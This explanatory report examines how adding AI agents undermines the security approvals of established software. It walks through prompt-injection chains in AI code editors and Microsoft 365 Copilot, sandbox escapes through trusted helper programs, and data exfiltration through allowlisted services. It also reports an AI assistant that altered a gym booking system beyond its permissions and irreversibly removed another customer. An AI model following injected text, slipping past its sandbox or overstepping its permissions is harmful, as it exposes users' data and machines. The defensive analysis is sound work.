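# Re-assessing the security of established software when AI components are added

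## What a security approval covers and what an AI component changes

Re-assessing established software means checking whether a program that was judged secure enough to use is still secure enough after it or its surroundings have changed. In the 2020s a common change is the addition of an AI component, which is a trained model and the code that feeds it input and uses its output. Vendors have added such components to code editors, office suites and the systems that build and release software, often without altering the older program, called the host software. The host software may have years of testing and use behind it, and a formal approval such as a certificate or an authorisation to operate. How much of this record still counts depends on what the approval covered.

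### An argument with conditions

Engineers who prepare approvals assess software for a particular use in a particular environment, although people often speak of security as a property of the program itself. In safety engineering, an approval is based on a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

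A security evaluation under Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for judging the security of IT products, starts from a document called the security target. In it, the developer defines what is being evaluated, which may be a whole product or only part of one, and which configurations are permitted. The document also lists the assets to protect, the threats to them and the assumptions about the surroundings. The standard defines a threat as an adverse action by an agent on an asset. One of its examples is a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who is paid to remotely copy confidential files from a company network.

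Evaluators treat assumptions differently from everything else in the document. They look for plainly unrealistic ones, but otherwise accept them as true without testing them. Typical assumptions are that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network, that users have had enough training, or that no other application runs on the same workstation. The customer is responsible for making sure the assumptions hold.

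An approval of this kind is therefore conditional. The protections counter the listed threats if the product meets its requirements and its surroundings are as assumed. The approval is also tied to a specific version. According to *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a page from the standard's users' forum (CCUF), a certificate for version 1.0 of a product does not apply to version 1.0.1, although there is a procedure for handling such changes.

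Most software never goes through a Common Criteria evaluation, but the people who approve it rely on a similar argument, usually with less documentation. They draw mainly on four kinds of evidence. The first is a threat model, a written account of what needs protection, from whom, how an attack could come, and what its writers assume. It helps reviewers find the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, such as the point where a web server receives a form from a stranger's browser. The second is code review, which concentrates on those boundaries. Someone reads the program and checks that it refuses a request from a person without permission, or a file with a malformed header. The third is regression tests, fixed tests that developers repeat after each change to show that earlier behaviour still holds. The fourth is years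 of use, in which thousands of users have tried inputs that no tester thought of, which a laboratory cannot reproduce.

All this evidence applies only to certain inputs and conditions. A reviewer checks the code against the inputs that could reach it at the time, and a long service record covers the conditions the software met in use. The evidence supports no conclusion about other inputs or conditions, and nothing in the program shows where it stops applying.

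### Ariane 5 flight 501

The standard example is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which did not involve AI. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, the rocket veered off its path about 3,700 metres up, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's design, and its software in particular, was almost the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

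One routine in that software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the value exceeded that limit and the conversion failed with an error. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down on any error of this kind, because its writers expected random hardware faults, in which case a backup unit could take over. But the backup ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason one data cycle earlier. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

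The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause an overflow, found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three quantities were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but this was wrong for horizontal bias on the new rocket. Nobody had recorded the justification in the source code, and amid the mass of project documents the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

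Testing missed the fault because nobody tested the unit against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. Simulations of complete flights used software stand-ins instead of the real units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in assuming that equipment was proven "by previous use on Ariane 4", and found that a ground test with simulated signals for the new flight path would have exposed the problem. The routine served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement about restarting an interrupted countdown, a feature that launch teams had used once, in 1989.

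The fault was arguably in the code all along, and the Board calls it a design error, but Ariane 4's flight path kept it harmless. It became harmful because Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, which rereading the old software could not have revealed. Security is harder still because attackers deliberately search for assumptions that no longer hold, while Ariane 5 encountered one just by flying.

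### Why a prompt does not separate instructions from data

In most of the recent cases the AI component is built around a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text. On its own an LLM only returns text. It becomes an AI agent when developers give it tools, which are functions it can call, such as one that reads a file or sends a request. To call a tool, the LLM outputs text in an agreed format that names the tool and fills in the details. Conventional code reads this text, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from there, often for several rounds without human intervention. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other government cyber security agencies, also lists memory, external data sources and planning workflows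 as parts of an agent.

The model's input, called the prompt, usually combines text from the developer and the user, and may also include text from a stranger. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an LLM treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system. The developer's instruction asks the LLM to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the system adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the system, because the system fetches and processes the CV itself.

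This looks to many security specialists like SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name and builds each query by joining a fixed command, an opening quotation mark, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. A visitor named O'Brien can break the query by accident, because the apostrophe ends the quotation early and the database treats the rest of the name as part of the command. A malicious visitor does the same deliberately and adds text that the database will run as a command.

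Parameterised queries remove the cause of the fault. The program first sends the database the command with a placeholder for the name, for instance `SELECT balance FROM customers WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out the command's structure from that alone. The program then sends the name separately, as a value to compare with stored values, so no character in the name can alter that structure. This works because a database engine already uses different mechanisms to execute instructions and to store or compare data.

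An LLM does not separate instructions from data. The developer's request and the candidate's CV become one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can make an injection less likely to work by putting markers around the CV, and model makers can do so by training the model to favour instructions over text in the data that resembles them. But the markers are only more input to the same prediction, and the training shifts probabilities without creating a separate channel. Filters for known attack phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C concludes that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be mitigated as fully as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. This is a judgement about how current LLMs work, not a proof, but it gives approvers a reason not to wait for a patch.

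A confused deputy is a program that someone with lower privileges induces to use its high privileges on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The operators had given a compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority both from its user and from the permission the operators had given it, but could not specify which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. For debugging output, the compiler would then have had only the capability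 its user supplied, and a user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to supply.

Hardy's remedy requires a program to keep its sources of authority separate. An LLM cannot do this reliably because the user's request and the stranger's sentence are in the same sequence, so David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to plan for this confusion by assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and restricting that with deterministic safeguards. These are limits that conventional code or hardware enforces whatever the model outputs. He endorses a rule from an online exchange between two developers that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Under this rule, an agent that opens a stranger's email would lose every tool that the stranger could not have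 used directly.

The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* quotes the rule's author as admitting that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Looser designs leave a larger residual risk, the risk that remains after all chosen protections are in place. Where a system cannot tolerate that risk, David C suggests that an LLM may be the wrong choice. The NCSC later gave similar advice, calling in August 2026 for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to Mascellino (2026) in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

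### Four assumptions that can fail

An AI component can break four assumptions that older approvals depend on. These concern who can trigger a function, which input is only data, what a user's permissions will be used for, and whether a test that passed once will pass again. A hypothetical mail program, approved before anyone thought of connecting an LLM to it, illustrates them.

In the approved version, the program forwards a message only when a logged-in user presses a button. A stranger can send that user mail but cannot make the program forward any. The vendor then adds an AI agent that summarises the inbox and can also forward messages. A stranger's message can now cause the LLM to call the forwarding function. The function and its login check are unchanged, and the check succeeds because the user is logged in. The threat model is out of date because it doesn't include strangers who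 send mail among the people able to reach that function.

Before the LLM was added, the host software treated the body of a message only as data. The original reviewers worried about attachments containing executable code and malformed files that could crash the program. They didn't need to check ordinary sentences, because no part of the software acted on their meaning. Once an LLM processes the inbox, it may treat any sentence there as an instruction, even one sent by a stranger. The same is true of file names and calendar entries if the LLM's input includes them. The old input checks help little, because an injected sentence is well-formed text. In effect, the boundary between trusted and untrusted text now lies inside the prompt, where the host software has no code to enforce it.

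Access control determines what an account may do, but not what its owner uses it for. Administrators grant broad permissions on the unstated assumption that staff will use only a small part of them, at human speed and with some regard for other people. When a Common Criteria evaluation assumes that administrators are not malicious, for example, the customer can back this up with penalties in the administrators' contracts, but those penalties do not deter an AI agent running under an administrator's account.

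This assumption can fail without any attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a case, reported by ABC News on 10 August 2026, in which an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system so that it could book classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user wanted a place in a class but had not explicitly approved this way of getting one. The Directorate classifies the incident as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have covered it.

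The fourth assumption is that a single passed test can stand for all later runs. This holds for conventional code, which handles a message the same way each time if the input and state are the same. It often fails for AI agents, whose behaviour may depend on model outputs that are "probabilistic rather than fully predetermined", in the words of UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. The same input can therefore give different outputs on different runs, which is called non-determinism. If the mail agent ignores an injected instruction in one test, the tester knows that it can ignore the instruction, but not yet how often it will.

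### The case for leaving unchanged code alone

Under the Common Criteria rules for keeping certificates valid, a product counts as changed when the same basic version moves into a new operational environment. The rules, set out in CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), also provide for re-assessing an unchanged product because attack techniques have changed. Japan's certification scheme describes the same procedure in IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*, last updated in September 2025. System owners can reasonably object that nobody touched the old code, its regression tests still pass, and a new review costs money. The Common Criteria rules partly support this objection, since they start from the principle that evaluators need not repeat their earlier work every time something changes. Whether the old security argument still holds is a separate question from whether a law or contract requires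 the owner to seek a new approval.

These rules look beyond the code because an approval says only that the software is secure if certain assumptions hold. Those assumptions can become false even if the code never changes. Hardy described this happening to his compiler, whose output routine was correct when its programmers wrote it but "became wrong" when the operators gave the compiler an extra permission.

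Access control limits what an AI agent can do, but it does not protect users from harmful actions taken through their own accounts. A stronger version of the objection accepts that the surroundings have changed but holds that good host software already copes with hostile users. If the program enforces every limit against a malicious person with a valid login, an AI agent with the same login can do no more than that person could. This is correct, and it is a strong reason to give agents accounts with few rights, but the old approval counted the user among the people to protect. A mail program, for example, is designed to let its owner forward every message. If a stranger's text causes an agent to forward them, the owner is harmed even though every access rule has worked correctly.

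The objectors are partly right about cost. Much of the old evidence, such as the review of the encryption code or the tests of the file parser, stays usable because the agent does not affect the code it covers. A re-assessment can begin with the recorded assumptions and check whether the AI component makes each one false. Assumptions that no one recorded, or that someone recorded where no reviewer would look, are harder to check. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which of Ariane's variables to leave unprotected, but outside reviewers did not see the reasoning behind that choice until the rocket was lost.

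## Code editors with AI agents: the IDEsaster findings

Many programmers work in an integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor that also checks code as they type, runs their tests and starts the finished program. People had used Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and JetBrains's editors for years before vendors connected AI agents to them. Such an agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, while most of the editor's older code stays the same. That code was written on the assumption that a person decides what goes into a project's files. Nobody had much reason to write this assumption down, and it failed once agents could edit the files too.

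Security researcher Ari Marzouk tested code editors with AI agents for six months and published the results in December 2025 in a post titled *IDEsaster*. Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten products. The products include complete editors, such as Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro and Zed, and assistants that run inside an existing editor, such as GitHub Copilot, Roo Code, Cline and JetBrains's Junie. Twenty-four of the vulnerabilities have a CVE number, the standard identifier for publicly known vulnerabilities. Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) that the biggest surprise was that several attack chains worked against every AI editor tested.

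### Adding the editor to the threat model

In earlier attacks on coding agents, injected text made an agent use its tools to change its own configuration. A threat model based on those attacks covers the model, its tools and the agent's settings. A reviewer who follows it will check, for example, whether a tool accepts a file path outside the project or whether the agent can add to the list of commands it may run without asking, but will not examine the underlying editor. Marzouk told The Hacker News that makers of AI editors "treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years".

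Marzouk's revised threat model adds everything the editor does automatically when a file appears or changes. A typical attack starts with text from a stranger, perhaps in a project's README file or on a web page that the user asked the agent to read. The text acts as a prompt injection, causing the model to call a tool that needs no confirmation, usually one that writes a file inside the project. The editor then reacts to the new file as it always has. Neither the file-writing tool nor the editor needs to contain a bug in the ordinary sense, so a reviewer who examined each separately could pass both.

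The same attack reached so many products because they share an editor. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are modified copies of VS Code, and Copilot, Roo Code and Cline run inside it as extensions. Their makers chose different models and wrote different tools, but the products read the same kinds of settings files and respond to them in much the same way. An attack that exploits one of these responses can therefore work against all of them until each maker blocks it. JetBrains and Zed have their own editors with comparable features, so an attacker can use the same approach but has to adapt it to different files.

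### A validation file that the editor downloads

Programmers keep many settings in JSON, a text format for structured data. A JSON file can include the web address of a schema, a second file that lists the allowed fields and the values they can hold. The editor downloads the schema automatically and uses it to underline mistakes and suggest field names.

This was a reasonable convenience while people wrote the files. A programmer normally points to a well-known public schema, and the request tells the server little except that somebody is using it. A programmer who wanted to leak company secrets had easier ways to do so.

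When a code editor includes an agent, a stranger's text can influence the web address from which the editor downloads a schema. An agent that has read a confidential file can write part of its contents into that address. When the editor requests the schema, it sends that data to whoever runs the server. A rule that the agent must ask before using the network does not apply, because the editor makes the request. NVD's *CVE-2025-49150 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this flaw in Cursor before version 0.51.0, where the editor made such requests by default and without confirmation. The entry assumes that the attacker has already succeeded with a prompt injection, which the flaw itself does not provide.

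Cursor responded by switching off schema downloads by default, which also removed a feature that human users relied on. In the forum thread *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a user complains of losing suggestions and error checks even in the most basic project files. VS Code has since added an allowlist of domains from which it may download schemas, but a Cursor staff member replied that Cursor did not yet have this setting and that there was no date for it. The staff member suggested enabling downloads only in trusted projects, and agreed with the user that this reduces exposure but does not isolate the agent from the rest of the machine. An editor built from another editor's code, as Cursor is from VS Code, may therefore have the original's risky features long before it gets the protections added later.

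### A setting that names a program

Some editor settings contain the location of a program. For instance, VS Code can check PHP code by running the PHP program specified in its settings. Programmers need this setting because a machine may have several versions of PHP, and different projects may require different ones.

This setting gives a person working on their own project no new power, because anyone who can change it can also run the same program from a terminal. Makers of AI agents, however, often let an agent edit project files freely but require confirmation before it runs a command. If the agent can change the setting, it can name a program chosen by an attacker, and the editor will run that program at the next check, so permission to edit files also lets the agent run code. The Hacker News notes that this attack depends on automatic approval of file edits, which the affected products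 enabled by default for edits inside the project.

VS Code's developers recognized part of this danger before the editor had AI agents. Settings stored in a project are shared with it, so a stranger could publish a project whose settings name a harmful program. The developers added Workspace Trust, which asks whether the user trusts a folder and otherwise opens it in Restricted Mode, with risky functions off. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, the PHP setting takes effect only in trusted folders, because changing it "could run a malicious program". This protects users from a project that is already hostile when they open it, but not from an agent that reads something on a web page and changes the setting after they have correctly marked their own project as trusted.

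Some makers have since started requiring confirmation for such edits. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes a default that lets agents edit ordinary project files and save the changes directly to disk without approval, but requires approval for edits to configuration files. The protection therefore depends on which files the maker classifies as configuration files.

### Why blocking one file is not enough

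VS Code usually stores a project's settings in a folder named `.vscode`, but stopping agents from writing there unasked is an incomplete fix. When a user opens several folders in one window, called a multi-root workspace, VS Code stores the workspace's settings in a separate file that can be outside the protected folder. Marzouk found that an agent able to edit this file could again cause the editor to run code. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Roo Code each received a CVE number for this flaw.

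mrubens (2025) admits in the Roo Code advisory, *Potential Remote Code Execution via .code-workspace*, that the product had not protected `.code-workspace` files in the same way as the `.vscode` folder. The advisory rates the attack as highly complex because the attacker needs a way to influence the prompt and the user must have turned on automatic approval. According to the advisory, the planted commands may run when someone reopens the workspace. The Hacker News describes a faster version in which the code runs without anyone reopening the workspace. Roo Code fixed its flaw in version 3.26.0, in September 2025.

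Researchers kept finding files of this kind in 2026. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) examined Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. These products can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox. In Cursor, one such file was a copy of the Python interpreter inside the project, which the editor's Python extension ran while looking for available interpreters. Another was a configuration file that Cursor read even though its format belongs to a different product, Claude Code. Cursor fixed both flaws.

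*The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes a related group of flaws that need no prompt injection. The company Manifold Security published eight of them in September 2026, in seven coding agents that run in a terminal. Git, the program that most teams use to record versions of their files, has a performance setting that holds a command for finding out which files have changed. The coding agents ask Git for this information when they start, which makes Git run the command. In a project sent as a zip file, the sender can have set that command, and it runs outside the agent's sandbox without prompting the user. "The vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new", Manifold wrote. A model that resisted every injected instruction would not have stopped the command, because the conventional code around the model calls Git before the model has read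 anything.

Attackers can also exploit built-in web browsers, another host feature. In *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, Smith (2026) reported in November on a class of flaws in Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop that let malicious pages steal credentials, read local files and even get agents to disable their own safeguards.

Probably no one could write a complete list of dangerous files for an editor such as VS Code, because extensions from thousands of independent developers run inside it, and each can read files of its own and start programs because of them. Daniel Imms, of the VS Code team, conceded that for this reason the core program cannot determine what trusting a folder will enable. The safer design starts with no files allowed and adds those an agent needs, though it will interrupt users more often.

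### "Secure for AI" and the proposed protections

Marzouk calls the general remedy "Secure for AI". It adds to two existing principles: "secure by design", which means treating security as a requirement from the start, and "secure by default", which means shipping a product with its safe settings on. Under "Secure for AI", software makers should also consider how someone could abuse a product's AI components over time. For an established editor, this means that a feature approved for human use needs another security review once an agent can trigger it.

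The protections Marzouk recommends to makers vary widely in strength. Giving each tool as few privileges as possible and running commands in a sandbox are deterministic safeguards. Reducing how much outside text reaches the prompt gives an attacker fewer openings. Marzouk also advises makers to harden the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, but this is the weakest measure because it only adds text to the prompt. Finally, Marzouk advises testing for familiar faults such as file paths that lead outside the project.

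Sandboxing an agent's terminal commands would not on its own stop either of the attacks worked through above, because both use a file edit followed by an action of the editor itself. VS Code's sandbox covers terminal commands and can also cover some helper servers. The built-in tools that edit files are not sandboxed and rely on permission checks instead, according to Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. VS Code asks for confirmation before supported edits to sensitive files, but Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that automatic approval modes can bypass this check. It also warns that the sandbox for Copilot sessions allows outgoing network connections by default.

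To address the cause more directly, Cohen and colleagues propose that helper programs outside the sandbox run under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. They also want products to record whether a file came from the user, the project or the agent. An editor could then refuse to run a program that only the agent had named. Their company sells a product that tracks these handovers, so it has an interest in the diagnosis, but the fixes that Cursor and OpenAI issued for several of the flaws support that diagnosis.

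Marzouk also advises users to open only projects they trust in AI editors and to check web pages for hidden instructions before adding them to a prompt. Few people can check pages reliably, since the instructions may consist of characters that do not show on screen. The advice about trusted projects leads to a disagreement that appears in most of these reports.

### Whose risk is an untrusted project?

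Makers responded to the IDEsaster findings in different ways. The schema flaw has CVE numbers for Cursor, Roo Code and Junie, but not for GitHub Copilot or Kiro. Anthropic addressed that flaw and the one involving program settings by adding a security warning to Claude Code, its coding agent. In its bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS, which makes Kiro, thanked Marzouk and others for help with a set of prompt injection flaws. One fix requires confirmation before an agent changes certain Kiro settings files, but only if the user has chosen supervised mode. AWS also reminded customers to choose their own security controls under a "shared responsibility" model.

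Several makers have argued that the risk is the user's responsibility, in which case a warning can be a defensible response. *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026) reports this argument at length. In January 2026 the security company Jamf described real attackers who sent programmers a project, often disguised as a job test, with commands that VS Code ran once the victim trusted the folder. Imms, the VS Code team member, replied in an online discussion that a code editor is meant to run a project's code, and that "it's really on the user to not dismiss the giant modal security warning".

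A programmer who downloads, builds and runs a hostile project will be harmed with or without an AI agent, and no editor can prevent that while still doing its job. If an editor's maker treated every hostile project as a flaw in its product, it would never run out of flaws to fix. Google accepted two of the findings in Antigravity as valid but lowered their rating because an attacker would first need to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing an injection.

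The argument depends on the user deciding before anything happens, but in several cases the decision came too late. Heaton reports that in Claude Code and another agent, the command in the Git settings ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, describes a similar flaw in Cursor's command-line agent, which Manifold reported on 20 July 2026. Within three days, Cursor moved the command behind the trust prompt. It then closed the report as having no security impact, partly because the user must first download or open a hostile project. Manifold answered that downloading projects is what the product is for, and that Cursor had issued a CVE number for an earlier flaw with the same precondition. Manifold also said that current versions still ran the command outside the sandbox, even when users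 had switched the sandbox on.

A confirmation prompt also protects users less if it gives the wrong information. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, tested six coding assistants with symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A project can contain a link with a harmless name that leads to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. In Claude Code, the true target appeared in the model's reasoning text, but the confirmation prompt showed only the harmless name. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before showing the accept and reject buttons. AWS, Cursor and Google fixed their products, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report without announcing a fix.

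Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Current versions of Claude Code nevertheless warn about such links. Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32 after an internal review, nine days before the report arrived. This is hard to reconcile with Wiz's account, which lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected.

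A user's decision to trust a folder can go out of date, even if it was correct when made. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could keep trusting a folder after its configuration had changed, so a single malicious contribution to a familiar project could run code without a new prompt. Mindgard recommends tying trust to the content that will run and asking again when that content changes. A prompt injection can also come from a web page, in which case the user may not have opened an untrusted project.

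Careful users may want to ask the agent whether an unfamiliar project is safe, but in VS Code agents do not run in Restricted Mode, so users have to trust the project before the agent can help them judge it. Cursor leaves Workspace Trust off by default, notes that its restricted mode breaks the AI features, and advises people to open untrusted projects in "a basic text editor instead". This advice is sound, but it implies that Cursor is unsuitable for a common task.

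Some makers have taken on more of the responsibility for security. In *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default*, Swanson (2025) announced that Zed would open new projects in a restricted mode, on the principle that the manufacturer carries the initial burden of security. In January 2026, AWS issued a CVE number (*CVE-2026-0830*, 2026) for a Kiro flaw that required the user to open a hostile project. Cursor later cited the same precondition when it closed Manifold's report. In the discussion of Jamf's findings, Imms had doubted that VS Code would ever open everything in Restricted Mode, but by July GitHub (2026) was listing a change that came close, letting users browse a new folder safely before deciding whether to trust it.

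Responsibility for the risk can reasonably be divided according to what users and editor makers can each know. Users can judge where a project came from, and it is fair to hold them responsible for running its code after a clear and timely warning. But they cannot see that an editor has already run a command, or that an agent's small edit to a settings file will start a program, and only the maker can prevent those things. The maker's responsibility grows as agents ask for approval less often. Under Anthropic's *How we approach security*, users are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. According to Anthropic's guide to its Claude Code extension for VS Code, however, recent versions start by default in a mode that edits most project files without asking. An automatic classifier reviews most actions in the user's place. If users never see an edit, the claim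 that they accepted its risk rests almost entirely on their decision to trust the folder.

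## Microsoft 365 with Copilot: data leaks through trusted services

It is harder for office workers to avoid receiving a stranger's email than for programmers to avoid opening a stranger's project. Microsoft 365 includes Word, the Outlook mail program, the Teams chat service and two file stores, SharePoint and OneDrive. The suite has always kept outside mail close to confidential files, which was tolerable partly because the text of an email had no effect on those files unless an employee acted on it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft added to the suite, can read both the mail and the files to answer a single question. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that strangers could use Copilot to steal data. In two of the attacks, the data left through Microsoft services that the browser had permission to contact.

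### Permissions, link filtering and the browser's allowlist

The oldest protection is access control. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot acts on behalf of the user and can open only what that user could already open. Microsoft says this also limits prompt injection, since an attacker who hijacks Copilot gets no further than the user's own permissions. This does limit the damage, but an attacker who hijacks a finance director's Copilot could still reach the director's whole mailbox.

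Copilot uses these permissions whenever it answers a question. It first searches the user's mail, files and chats for related passages and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Outsiders cannot query a company's Copilot, but they can email an employee, and the search may later add that email to the prompt next to internal documents.

Copilot has several protections against injected instructions. A classifier trained to recognise them checks incoming text, and a filter removes links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot also needs the user's approval for actions such as sending an email. Microsoft hired Casaba Security to test nine Copilot products.

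The last barrier is the browser's content security policy (CSP), a list supplied by the web page of the sites from which it may load images and other material. A browser requests images without a click from the user, and the image's address can carry stolen data to the server's owner, as with Cursor's schema downloads. The CSP is meant to prevent this by blocking requests to sites that are not on the list.

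### EchoLeak: one email and a Teams service

Aim Labs, the research group of a company that sold protections for AI systems, reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an attacker could use a single email to take data from a Copilot user who never opened it or clicked on anything. The attack worked only if the user asked Copilot a question that led its search to retrieve the email. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many common office subjects, so that some part of it would match an ordinary question.

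The classifier should have stopped the email before it reached the model. The researchers worded their instructions as a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through. This kind of filtering could work only if instructions for an AI looked different from ordinary business mail, which is full of requests. Ravia blames a shortage of good training data. More data would probably help, but the same sentence can be a legitimate request when it comes from a manager and an injection when it comes from a stranger.

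The link filter failed because of an ordinary programming oversight. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation with several ways to write a link. The filter caught the usual one but missed a variant that lists the address separately from the link text. It missed the same variant for images, so the attack no longer needed a click.

The remaining obstacle was the CSP, whose allowlist did not include the attacker's server. The researchers searched the allowlist for a service that would contact the server for them. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the user first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams did not require this. It accepts a web address, fetches whatever is there and passes it on. The browser sent its image request to Teams, which the CSP allowed, and Teams requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text.

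The CSP worked as specified. It controls which servers the browser contacts, but not what those servers do next. Allowing Teams was safe only if Microsoft's servers would not forward the browser's requests outside Microsoft.

Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might still have alerted the user. The email contained an instruction not to mention it as a source, and Copilot left it out. Source references are useful for checking facts, but they cannot serve as a deterministic safeguard because the model writes them.

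No permission check failed, because the user was entitled to see everything that leaked. Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. It is a form of the confused deputy problem.

Microsoft began fixing the flaw in April 2025 and finished the fix on its own servers in May, according to the timeline that *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) compiled from public reports. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded exploitation as "none" in the entry reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Customers would have had trouble confirming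 this themselves, because the theft would have looked to them like a browser loading a picture from Teams. According to Ravia, they also had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

### SearchLeak: three weaknesses in a row

A year later, on 15 June 2026, the data security company Varonis published a second attack on the business version of Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) concerns Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. This time the victim had to click one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that check links by their domain would not have flagged it.

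Search pages often put the query into the web address so that people can save or share a search. On a conventional search page, an attacker who writes such a link can choose what the victim searches for, but the results appear only on the victim's screen. Copilot passed the text in the address to its model as a prompt and ran it when the page opened, so an attacker could ask for more than a search. In the demonstration, the text was an instruction to find an email and write its subject line into the address of an image.

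Microsoft had foreseen that an answer might contain dangerous markup, the code that makes a browser display an image or a button. Its safeguard wrapped the answer in a block that browsers show as plain text, but only after the answer was finished. Copilot displays an answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it, and the browser acts on each piece as it arrives. The browser had therefore already requested the image by the time the safeguard was applied.

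The CSP still blocked the attacker's server, so the researchers again used a service on the allowlist. To find pictures similar to one that a user supplies, Bing fetches the picture from whatever address it receives. The browser contacted Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server at an address that contained the subject line.

Security specialists call this last weakness server-side request forgery and have known about it for well over a decade. They usually worry that an attacker will use the server to reach machines inside a company's network. Bing's image search looks harmless by comparison, because it fetches public images and an outsider who gives it a URL reveals only what they already knew. The late cleaning was also of little use to an attacker who could not put markup into someone else's answer, and a search URL that only ran a search could at worst waste the victim's time.

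Copilot connected the weaknesses in the search page, the display code and Bing. It treated the stranger's sentence as a request, searched the victim's mail with the victim's permissions and wrote what it found into a web address that the browser then used. Varonis points out that fixing any one of the weaknesses would have stopped the attack. Because none was enough on its own, separate teams reviewing the three components could each reasonably have given their own weakness a low priority.

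Besides subject lines, the attack could have exposed the contents of emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that mailboxes contain one-time login codes and password-reset links, many of them still valid for several minutes.

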